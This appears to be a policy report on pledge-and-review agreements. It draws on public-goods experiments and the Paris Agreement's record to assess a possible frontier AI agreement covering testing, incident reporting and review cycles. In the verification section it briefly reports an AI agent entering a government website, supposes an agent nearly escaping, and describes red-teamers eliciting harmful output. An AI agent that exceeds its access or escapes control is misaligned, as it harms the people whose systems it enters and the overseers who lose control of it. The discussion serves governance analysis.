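Linking worked best when the gains from trade were high or enough players had committed in advance. It did harm when one player could impose it and the gains were low. All 20 groups in that version linked after the first vote, and their average payoff fell from 11.3 tokens to 10.8. In about half of such attempts, the players failed to coordinate. When one player could impose linking and the gains were high, groups that linked after the first vote contributed 85%, compared with 37% in groups that did not. Both earned 18.9 tokens on average because lost trade cancelled the benefit of higher contributions.

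In 15 of 18 cases, groups did not recover from such failures and either kept failing or gave up on linking. Groups that needed several votes to link took longer to start, but they could try again later without having damaged their trade. Another version required the same number of votes for linking but did not bind those who voted for it. It did no better than letting one player decide, which suggests that the commitment mattered more than the vote.

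Linking trade to cooperation can help only if a country would lose more from a trade war than it gains from free riding. The experiment covered only cases that met this condition. For a government that expected a lasting strategic advantage from racing ahead in AI, the gain might outweigh the loss, and a threat to its trade would then start a dispute without changing its policy. Where the condition holds, the results support an agreement whose trade restrictions begin only after enough important countries have committed.

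### Criticism from abroad and public opinion

The players in the laboratory had no voters to answer to, but advocates of public review hope that it will work partly through domestic politics. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, by Tingley and Tomz, tested this in survey experiments with national samples of Americans. Criticism from foreign countries increased public support for complying with the Paris Agreement. It was more effective against governments that had partly kept their commitments than against those that had done nothing, and even governments that had partly complied could reduce its effect. Review may therefore put less pressure on the governments that need it most.

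Joining an agreement may itself affect public opinion. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) describes related American experiments in which support for emissions controls was much higher when respondents considered scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris Agreement. Experiments by Casler (2024) suggest that American candidates who play down climate pledges may lose votes.

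Survey evidence from other countries partly conflicts with the laboratory results. *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* describes a survey of about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. Learning that other countries had failed to cut their emissions was unlikely to weaken support for the agreement, whereas the German students contributed less when they saw others free riding. The students were giving up their own money, while supporting a policy in a survey costs nothing.

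Conditional promises also did less well in surveys. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. One government's pledge increased public support for ambitious policies in other countries only if the pledge was unconditional. The laboratory rules guaranteed that the condition would apply, but nothing guarantees this when a foreign government promises to act if others do, and people may hear the promise as an excuse for waiting.

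People who attend climate negotiations are fairly optimistic that public criticism works. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes a survey of more than 800 registrants at UN climate conferences. Of those surveyed, 77% supported using the Paris reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected such comparisons to have a substantial effect. Many of the respondents know how governments respond to criticism, but they also have a professional stake in the process.

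Public opinion may be harder to shift on AI than on climate change. Voters can understand a missed emissions target fairly easily, but a government that let a company shorten its tests for dangerous capabilities might face little public anger until something went wrong.

### From students to governments

Unlike treaties, experiments can isolate the effect of a rule, because researchers can add a review for one group but not another and keep everything else the same. They are much less useful for estimating how large the effect would be among governments, because a student who breaks a promise in an experiment risks a bad grade from anonymous strangers, while a government risks its reputation in many other negotiations. On the other hand, the students knew exactly what everyone had contributed, and reviewers of AI pledges would not.

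The small groups are a serious limitation for climate policy, which involves nearly 200 countries, but less of one for frontier AI, where a few countries matter most. They may also explain why participation in the laboratory hardly depended on how demanding the procedure was. In the enforced version of the experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels, 83% of players took part when they chose their own commitments and 82% when they negotiated a common minimum. Harstad's model suggests that easier terms bring in few extra members when there are only four potential ones.

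In several experiments, participants fell short of their own promises or goals. The German students gave less than they pledged, and the mock UN delegates committed less than their own global goals required. In the unenforced game with individual commitments, players promised 65% of the best investment and delivered 34%. The Singapore players did what they promised, but only because they had promised so little.

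Rules that made one player's effort depend on the others' also worked in several settings. They included the veto in Auckland, the common minimum in Munich and the trade agreement that took effect only after enough players had committed. Each let people offer more with less fear of being exploited. The evidence for any single rule is weaker, since most have been tested in only one or two of these experiments. The evidence also comes mainly from games with binding commitments, though the common minimum helped even when commitments were not binding.

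None of these games gave a player a lasting advantage for contributing less. Governments fear that a rival could gain such an advantage in AI, so they will probably be more reluctant to go first than the students were.

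## The Paris Agreement on climate change

The Paris Agreement, in force since November 2016, is the largest test of pledge and review among governments. Almost every country belongs to it, and most members submit pledges and reports, though often late. Projected warming is lower than it was in 2015, but it is hard to tell how much of that improvement the treaty caused. The pledges still fall far short of the treaty's temperature goal.

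### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries, which were supposed to bring their combined emissions about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. As a penalty, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of it, but no country had to accept a target for that period. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and Japan and Russia stayed in but refused a second round of targets, so the penalty had little force.

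Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol and failed. A group of leaders drafted a short accord near the end, and the conference "took note" of it without adopting it. The accord invited countries to write down their own targets for 2020. More than 80 did so, including the United States, China and India, which had no binding emissions targets under Kyoto.

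The Paris Agreement made this improvised process routine. In Harstad's model, the change occurs because easier terms attract more members. Most governments had submitted pledges before the Paris conference opened, so the negotiators mainly had to settle how countries would report on their pledges and when they would make new ones.

### What the treaty requires

A country's pledge under the Paris Agreement is called its "nationally determined contribution". According to *The Paris Agreement*, a guide from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), countries submit these pledges every five years, and each is meant to be more ambitious than the one before. Every two years, governments also report their emissions and their progress. Technical experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions in an open session.

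A global stocktake every five years then compares the combined effort with the treaty's goal, which is to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. The stocktake does not assess individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in 2023, in time to inform the pledges for 2035, and the next is due in 2028.

Some of these steps are legal duties and others are not.

| Step | Binding in law? | If a country fails |
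|---|---|---|
| Submit a pledge every five years | Yes | A committee can take the matter up with the government |
| Report on emissions and progress | Yes | A committee can take the matter up with the government |
| Adopt domestic measures aimed at the pledge | Yes, but each government chooses its own | No penalty |
| Go further than the previous pledge | The treaty expects it | No penalty |
| Meet the target | No | No penalty |

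The committee is made up of experts, and the treaty describes its work as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". If a pledge or report is missing, the committee can ask the government for an explanation and help it draw up a plan. The committee has no authority to decide that a target is too weak.

The agreement's separation of binding duties from non-binding targets helped to bring the United States in. On the last day in Paris, American officials noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. They feared that a binding target would need the approval of the Senate, which had never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and the organisers changed the word to "should". President Obama could then join without the Senate's approval, with the drawback that President Trump could leave the same way.

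### Who takes part, and how late

The treaty has 194 parties. Iran, Libya, Yemen and, since January 2026, the United States are outside it, according to CFR, an American foreign policy institute.

Countries have found it harder to meet the Paris Agreement's deadlines than to join it. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, and when most countries missed that date, the UN asked for them by September. The table tracks the submissions using UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), a later UNFCCC update, CNA's *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), and UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from this year's climate summit.

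| Date | Parties with a new pledge | Share of world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | About 30% |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | 69% |
| 31 August 2026 | 154 | 71% |
| 9 November 2026 | 163 | Not given |

Twenty-one months after the original deadline, 84% of the parties had submitted a new pledge. The biggest increase came in the six weeks before the 2025 summit, which suggests that governments responded more to the prospect of arriving without a pledge than to the deadline. That increase is overstated because the European Union and its 27 members share one pledge but count as 28 parties. Another 41 parties had submitted pledges by August 2026, but the share of emissions covered rose by only two percentage points. The late pledges came mostly from smaller emitters, and the UN had also stopped counting the American pledge.

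Reporting has a similar record. WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) says that 137 parties, which account for about 85% of emissions, have submitted their first progress report, due at the end of 2024. The UN's summary of those reports, published in October 2026, covers 2020 to 2022. A review this slow can suit power stations, which run for decades, but it would miss most developments in frontier AI, which changes every few months.

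### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and a timeline by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP) shows how easily it left and rejoined. Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the treaty's rules delayed it until 4 November 2020. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country rejoined 30 days later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and this exit took effect after one year.

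In January 2026 Trump also announced that the United States would leave the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that this exit is due in 2027. Only members of the parent treaty can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both.

No other country has followed the US out of the agreement. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes that even Argentina stayed in, although its president, Javier Milei, is ideologically close to Trump. Concern for reputation may not be the only reason. In February 2018, eight months after Trump announced the first withdrawal, the European Commission said the EU would not sign trade agreements with countries that had not ratified Paris. A government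 that left could therefore have lost the chance of a trade agreement with the EU, even though the Paris treaty itself sets no penalty for leaving.

Some governments have weakened their climate policies while remaining in the Paris Agreement. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from the independent research group Climate Action Tracker, names Canada and New Zealand alongside the United States as countries rolling back climate action at a "staggering level".

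The American exit had a fairly small effect on projected warming. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledge and net-zero target raises expected warming by 0.06–0.07°C. The United States produces roughly a tenth of the world's emissions, so the Paris Agreement can cover most emissions without it. An AI agreement without the United States would leave out most frontier AI development.

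The treaty has also survived a failed summit. COP31, the 2026 conference in Antalya, Türkiye, ended in November without an overarching agreement after almost 50 extra hours of talks, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Governments could not agree whether to repeat their 2023 Dubai promise to move away from fossil fuels. Russia and 22 Arab countries opposed any explicit mention of a phase-out, while the EU and others rejected a text without one. It was the first such failure since Copenhagen, according to Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. But the duty to pledge and report does not depend on a new consensus each year, and the next progress reports are still due on 31 December.

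### What the pledges add up to

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report compares pledges and policies with the Paris goal. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the newest projections. The table compares them with Climate Action Tracker's projections and with both organisations' 2015 estimates.

| Projected warming by 2100 | Current policies | Pledges for the next 10–15 years | Pledges plus net-zero targets |
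|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2015 | – | 3–3.5°C | – |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2015 | 3.6°C | 2.7°C | – |
| UNEP, October 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

The draft decision at Antalya, which governments never adopted, declared that the Paris Agreement "is working". As evidence, it compared the rise of "more than 4 °C" that some researchers had projected before Paris with the current projection of about 2.6 °C. This comparison overstates the treaty's effect, because the first figure is a high estimate of what would have happened without it and the second assumes that every government keeps its pledge.

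Climate Action Tracker's figures allow a fairer comparison. Its projection for current policies has fallen by 0.9°C since 2015, but its projection for near-term pledges has fallen by only 0.1°C. Governments as a group have roughly caught up with what they promised in 2015 and have promised little more for the years just ahead. Most of the added ambition is in net-zero targets, which the new pledges set for between 2040 and 2070, when few of the politicians who set them will be in office. The comparison is still rough, because the 2015 pledges included the American one and researchers have since changed their methods. Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of an apparent improvement in UNEP's 2025 projections, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency.

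*UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a UNEP summary reprinted by the climate blog Desdemona Despair, estimates that emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% lower than in 2025 if countries kept all their latest pledges. They would need to be 24% lower to stay below 2°C, and 45% lower to return to 1.5°C by the end of the century after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C. UNEP has concluded that countries can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C.

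The expectation that each pledge will go further has therefore had little effect in the latest round. IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, from the International Energy Agency, found that the pledges for 2035 require no faster annual cuts than those for 2030. Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) quotes UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, as saying that governments had promised to strengthen their pledges every five years, "yet each cycle has fallen short". Some of the new pledges seem to demand nothing. Russia's and Turkey's were weaker than their existing policies, and analysts expected China to meet its target, a cut of at least 7% by 2035, easily. (Climate Action Tracker ignores a target that is weaker than current policy and uses the policy projection instead.)

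Compliance looks good by comparison, since only 0.1–0.2°C of warming separates current policies from near-term pledges. Part of the reason is that the pledges are modest, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted. But the gap also narrowed in 2026 because the United States left and the UN replaced the American pledge with the country's current policies. The United States had been the country furthest behind its pledge. It had promised to cut emissions by at least 61% from 2005 levels by 2035 and had achieved about 17%. Apart from this change, UNEP found little overall progress in bringing policies into line with pledges.

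Actual emissions have also changed less than projected emissions. Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion.

### How much the treaty caused

The slower growth coincided with a collapse in the price of clean energy. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that since 2015 renewable capacity has grown three times faster than expected and solar power seven times faster. German subsidies and Chinese factories began lowering the price of solar panels well before Paris. The treaty may have increased demand for them, but many countries would have bought cheap panels anyway.

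The effects of domestic politics are just as hard to separate from those of membership. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement and in 2022 signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which analysts expected to bring American emissions about 40% below 2005 levels by 2030, compared with 30% under earlier policy. Trump left the agreement and ended tax credits for wind and solar projects. The same elections changed both membership and policy, so their moving together does not show that one caused the other.

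Researchers usually deal with such problems by comparing members with similar non-members. That was possible for the Kyoto Protocol, which bound some countries and not others. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) estimated that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. They found that it did not reduce the country's carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making its imports, because those imports rose. Hardly any countries remain outside the Paris Agreement, and Iran, Libya and Yemen differ from most members in too many ways to be useful comparisons.

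The available studies of the Paris period therefore answer narrower questions. UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. This is good evidence that governments can reduce emissions when they try, but it does not show how many of those policies they adopted because of Paris. In the UN's latest synthesis, 90% of parties said the first global stocktake had informed their new pledges, but a government could easily say this even if the stocktake had little influence.

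Comparisons with forecasts made before the treaty can't isolate its effect, because they include everything that has changed since. According to GreentechLead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035*, analysts before Paris had expected emissions to rise by 20–48% by 2035. The UN's 2025 analysis of new pledges projected a fall of about 12% from 2019 levels. The 2026 estimate, which included more pledges and excluded the American one, was a fall of 6%, or 9% if countries also meet their conditional targets, which depend on things like foreign aid. Even the smaller fall is a large change from the old forecast, but the treaty, cheaper technology and national politics all contributed to it in unknown proportions.

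### Two readings of the record

Economists who emphasise free riding expected voluntary pledges to disappoint. Before the Paris conference, in *Negotiating effective institutions against climate change*, Gollier and Tirole (2015) argued that such pledges leave the temptation to free ride unchanged and may encourage delay. A country that expects a stricter agreement later can improve its bargaining position by holding back now, since others will have to offer it more to join. Gollier and Tirole proposed either a single carbon price or a global cap with tradable permits, with penalties for countries that refused to take part.

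Scott Barrett, whose experiments with Dannenberg found no clear effect of review on contributions, also thinks an effective treaty has to change what countries gain by cooperating, which peer review alone does not do. The latest round of pledges fits this account fairly well, particularly those that are weaker than current policy.

Supporters of the Paris Agreement think the free-riding account leaves out how one country's efforts affect other countries. The political scientist Thomas Hale argued in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020) that early action can make later action cheaper and more popular. German households subsidised solar panels through high electricity bills in the 2000s, which helped make the panels affordable in Pakistan. If costs fall this way, a government that pledges little at first may be able to pledge more five years later, and a regular deadline gives its ministries a reason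 to reconsider the pledge.

*By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering temperature projections and in spurring renewable energy, policies and targets. The pledges have also improved in form. Of the countries that had submitted new pledges by September 2025, 89% had targets for the whole economy, up from 81% in their previous pledges. Such targets are easier to check, and they make it harder for a government to cut emissions in one industry while letting them grow in another.

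The evidence partly supports both sides. Projected warming under current policies has fallen, roughly as Hale's account would predict. But Climate Action Tracker finds that collective action has stalled for five years, even though clean energy kept getting cheaper. Repeated pledging seems to have worked best where the action was becoming attractive anyway, and there is little evidence that it persuades governments to accept large costs for others' benefit. AI developers may likewise find testing cheaper as methods improve, but delaying a valuable model would remain expensive.

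### What made the pledges reviewable

Nearly all climate pledges can be converted into one unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts methane and other gases by how much they warm the planet relative to carbon dioxide. Outsiders can therefore judge the pledges by adding up the plans of 154 countries and comparing the total with the goal. Frontier AI safety has no such unit, so its commitments cannot be added up in this way.

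The conversion takes some judgement, because governments state their pledges in different ways. One may promise a cut from a past year's emissions, another from what it would otherwise have emitted, and a third per unit of economic output. Estimates therefore differ. The UN estimates a 6–9% fall by 2035, while PBL's *The new NDCs for 2035* puts the fall at 8–9%, or 11–12% with conditional pledges. Neither estimate comes close to the 60% cut from 2019 levels that scientists associate with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

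Researchers can also estimate a country's emissions without its government's help, mainly from statistics on how much coal, oil and gas it produces, trades and burns. The United States has tested this by sharing less data. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency withheld American emissions data from the UN for the first time and is moving to end its domestic reporting programme. The US government also asked UNEP to remove American data from its 2025 report. UNEP declined, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), but added a footnote saying that the United States did not support the report. A year later, UNEP singled out the United States as the only major economy where emissions had risen sharply.

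Independent estimates of emissions are imprecise, especially for forests and farmland. UNEP puts world emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, give or take 5.5 billion, and cannot tell whether they rose or fell from the year before. An error of that size could hide a small breach of a pledge for several years, though not the difference between the 61% cut the United States promised and the 17% it achieved.

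## Proposals for a Paris-style agreement on frontier AI

Several researchers and officials want AI agreements to borrow from the Paris Agreement or from the climate conferences behind it. Their proposals borrow different parts, and none copies pledge and review exactly. The United States, the European Union and China could each write a first pledge today from measures they already have, but those pledges would change very little. Some of the people most worried about frontier AI would prefer a binding treaty from the start.

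### What the proposals take from climate diplomacy

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* makes the most direct case for an AI version of Paris. Like Harstad, it attributes the wide membership of Paris to countries' freedom to set their own targets. It warns that the countries contributing most to AI risk may stay out of the binding AI convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, as the United States stayed out of Kyoto.

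The article warns that pledges may be weak and that governments may avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. The United States and China would probably criticise each other freely, but each could dismiss the other's complaints as partisan. Most experts who compare AI governance with climate governance would rather copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science, than the climate treaties. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, a counterpart to this least controversial part of the climate system.

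Other researchers prefer the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, as a model. Maas and Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend a framework convention, a treaty that begins with loosely defined duties and adds detailed protocols later. Governments could write firm rules where they agree and understand the technology, and postpone the rest. To keep the treaty from staying vague, Maas and Villalobos would list the protocols at the outset and set dates for negotiating them. Cass-Beggs and others have proposed a convention of this kind with nine possible protocols. Klein and Patrick doubt that governments can conclude any such treaty soon. They expect non-binding declarations to come first, with different countries joining different initiatives, much as in climate policy.

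*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Paris Agreement, which took 21 annual conferences to produce and whose emissions targets are still not binding. Perlo prefers the example of the first conference, held in Berlin in 1995, where governments rejected earlier efforts as inadequate and began working towards binding targets, years before the scientific consensus was strong. Perlo wanted the next AI summit to open talks on an enforceable agreement, so that governments would have a text ready when the risks became concrete. That summit, in New Delhi, produced only voluntary schemes. Perlo also faults Kyoto's negotiators for misjudging what American politicians would ratify, and negotiators of a binding AI treaty could easily repeat that mistake.

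### Guterres's framework and Amodei's suggestions

In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly to "work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework" with credible and independent oversight (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). He also wanted the leading AI countries to share information about new risks and cooperate on testing. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop the framework "within the next year" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

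Guterres has not said whether countries would choose their own commitments, but in Barbados he spoke of strengthening national approaches without assuming that one model fits all, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He also wanted comparable assessments and common terminology, which reviewers would need if every country wrote its own pledge. But the United States would probably object to independent oversight, which would go further than review by other governments.

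The timetable is also uncertain. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes Guterres as asking states to "begin discussions", which is much easier than finishing a framework in a year. His term ends on 31 December, so someone else will have to pursue it. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit's own appeal was for more investment in the global South's AI capacity.

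Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made three suggestions to the Security Council on 23 September. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) summarises them, and the French news site ChannelNews (2026) quotes them more fully:

- Governments should begin with narrow agreements that every member can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons.
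- They should build systems of evaluation and verification that keep up with AI development, so that each state can see what frontier models can do and check whether the others are keeping their commitments.
- They should set common standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, along with a system for notifying one another of serious incidents.

The second suggestion would provide the review part of a pledge-and-review system. The others are closer to a common minimum, which did better than individual pledges in laboratory experiments. Amodei has a commercial interest in common rules, because they would bind Anthropic's competitors.

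Britain also wants a single set of global standards. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband promised to seek one when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China. But at the same meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international bodies should share best practices "to build domestic capacity", according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. National pledges would fit his position better than a single standard.

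### What the three largest regulators could pledge today

The United States could base a pledge on Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary access to models before release. Tanner and colleagues explain that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing and that the only purpose it gives for the access is to decide whether the government should classify the model as covered. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI centre evaluates models, is only consulted.

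That centre has separate agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but it is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect. A foreign reviewer might not learn which models the American pledge covered, because the process for designating them is classified. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* notes that the companies' Joint Commitment of September 2026 is mainly a form of self-regulation, so it would not fill the gap.

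The EU could pledge to enforce the AI Act. Companies that offer general-purpose models above the Act's compute threshold in the EU must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Mint's *AI safety crisis reaches UN* lists technical evaluations, corrective measures and fines among the Act's enforcement powers. The Act's duties also apply to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe, so the EU could make a meaningful pledge despite having few frontier developers.

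China has rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. Mint's summary also mentions security assessments and outside testing. A pledge to keep these rules would reveal little about frontier safety unless China also explained which dangers the assessments covered. A label identifies a video as synthetic but doesn't show whether the model that made it could help someone attack a power grid.

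The table gives some pledges that each government could make and marks the ones that would go beyond existing policy.

| Government | Possible pledge | Would it add anything? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Offer developers up to 30 days of voluntary pre-release access | No |
| United States | Publish how many models the government received, for how long, and what it tested | Yes, mainly transparency |
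| United States | Test every covered model before release | Yes, but it would need new powers or every developer's consent |
| EU | Enforce the AI Act's duties for the largest models | No |
| EU | Let experts from other countries examine its evaluations | Yes |
| EU | Keep those duties in force, without delays, until 2030 | Yes, if the EU would otherwise weaken them |
| China | Keep its security assessments and labelling rules | No |
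| China | Publish assessment results on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | Yes |

A pledge that repeats current policy could still have some value if that policy is easy to reverse. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and a future president could revoke Trump's. The EU recently postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although these are separate from the duties for general-purpose models. An international pledge might make such reversals more embarrassing, but it would probably not prevent many of them, since several governments have weakened their climate policies while remaining in the Paris Agreement.

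### What reviewers could check

Some pledges are much easier to check than others. The table compares four that governments often discuss.

| Pledge | What a government would report | Who could check it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Models released and tested, types of test, time allowed, and action taken on bad results | A national AI safety institute, or foreign institutes with access to the model | Weak tests, unfavourable results and models that a company uses only internally |
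| Incident reporting | Date, cause, harm and response for each serious incident | Victims, their governments, security researchers and journalists | Near misses, and attacks that nobody traces to an AI system |
| Access for outside evaluators | Who had access, to what, for how long, and whether they could publish | The evaluators themselves | Findings under confidentiality agreements, and models the company withheld |
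| Security of model weights | The security standard, the date of each audit and whether the company passed | Accredited auditors under government supervision | Specific weaknesses, and thefts that the company did not notice or disclose |

A government could report that it tested every model and still know little about their safety. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's results, and Britain's AI institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work they discuss, adds that poor results are easier to interpret than good ones. A model that cannot answer hard questions about biology probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but a novice with help from a model that can answer them might still fail in the laboratory.

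Incidents are easier for outsiders to check because the victim may report them. Australia's prime minister, for example, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website. If the American government had left the case out of an annual report, Australia could have pointed out the omission. But if a company stopped an agent just before it escaped, there would be no foreign victim to report it.

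Incidents are also difficult to count. Finke cites a database with 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors, and notes that it can be unclear whether the system, its user or its manufacturer was responsible. Countries that search thoroughly for incidents could easily appear more dangerous than those that don't search.

Outside evaluators' access ranges from using a model as a customer would to examining its weights and retraining it. Some researchers think that only public evaluators with security clearances should have the deeper access. Few governments would grant clearance to a rival's experts, so the deepest tests might take place only in the developer's country. Foreign institutes would then have to accept the results or do without them. They could at least ask whether the local evaluators chose their own tests and were free to criticise the developer.

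Security audits have the longest record in other industries. American nuclear plants, for example, undergo cybersecurity inspections. For AI, however, a detailed public audit could help someone steal a model's weights. A cleared auditor might instead keep the details confidential and report publicly only that a company met a particular standard. Even an honest company might not know that its weights had been stolen, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

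### The missing unit

National reports under such an agreement would list days of testing, audits, incidents and test scores, which countries cannot add together. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a country emits it, so a cut in one country can offset an increase in another. But one country doubling the time it spends testing models would not make up for another letting a criminal group steal a model's weights.

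Training compute is the most obvious candidate for a common unit because it can be counted and companies need large numbers of specialised chips to use much of it. But it measures how much computation went into training a model, not how safely the company trained it. Researchers also disagree about whether to include compute used after the main training run. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a company could reduce its compute while building a more dangerous model.

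Reporting hours of testing has a similar problem. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but no tester did so on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An annual report that listed only the 3,000 hours would have made the safeguards look much better than they were.

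An estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be a more useful measure than hours or compute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims for less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Developers cannot yet estimate the equivalent risk for a frontier model well enough for governments to negotiate over it.

Reviewers could still measure how widely members apply a practice. If members released 40 frontier models in a year and outside evaluators tested 30 of them before release, reviewers could ask at the next review why the other ten were not tested and whether that number had since fallen. Unlike the emissions totals used for climate change, this count would not show whether members had reduced the risk enough, and one of the ten untested models could be more dangerous than all the others combined.

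### A five-year cycle and fast-moving models

Under the Paris Agreement, countries make new pledges every five years. The UN's scientific panel, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, finds that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months. The table shows how much these tasks would grow between reviews if either rate continued.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
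|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |
| 5 years | 380 times | About 33,000 times |

Even at the slower rate, agents that could handle a one-hour task when a government wrote its pledge would be able to handle a task of more than nine working weeks while the pledge was still in force. The trend may not last five years, and a model that can do ten times as much work is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. But a list of dangerous capabilities written in 2026 would probably be out of date long before 2031. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to greet another tree.

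One reply is to hold reviews more often. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal for governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise a compute threshold, and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests conferences every three years for the much stricter treaty it proposes, but says the interval may need to be shorter. Under that treaty, technical staff could change detailed definitions between conferences.

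Many countries already miss the Paris deadlines, so yearly reports from all 193 UN members would be unrealistic. Only countries with frontier developers would need to report every year. The others could report every few years on matters such as how they prepare for incidents.

Another reply is to let events trigger a review. A government might promise to hold one within 30 days if a model could break into a well-defended network without human help. But the developer would probably know first, and might have an interest in interpreting its test results favourably. Some results are unclear even to a careful developer, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. Governments could copy Anthropic's cautious approach and start a review whenever a developer cannot show that its model is below the threshold.

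Other triggers for review depend less on test results. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. Review would then happen while the developer could still change its plans. Their treaty would also require a government to acknowledge another member's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A pledge-and-review system could set similar deadlines after a serious incident, alongside yearly reports and new pledges every year or two. Faster reporting would not make the reports easier for outsiders to verify.

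### How easily a member could leave

Several treaties in Finke's survey have different rules for leaving. The table compares some of them with the terms proposed for AI by Finke and by Scher and colleagues.

| Agreement | Notice | Main condition | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | None | The United States left twice |
| New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons | 3 months | Extraordinary events threaten the country's supreme interests | None, though Russia suspended its participation |
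| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | Extraordinary events, and no exit during an armed conflict | None |
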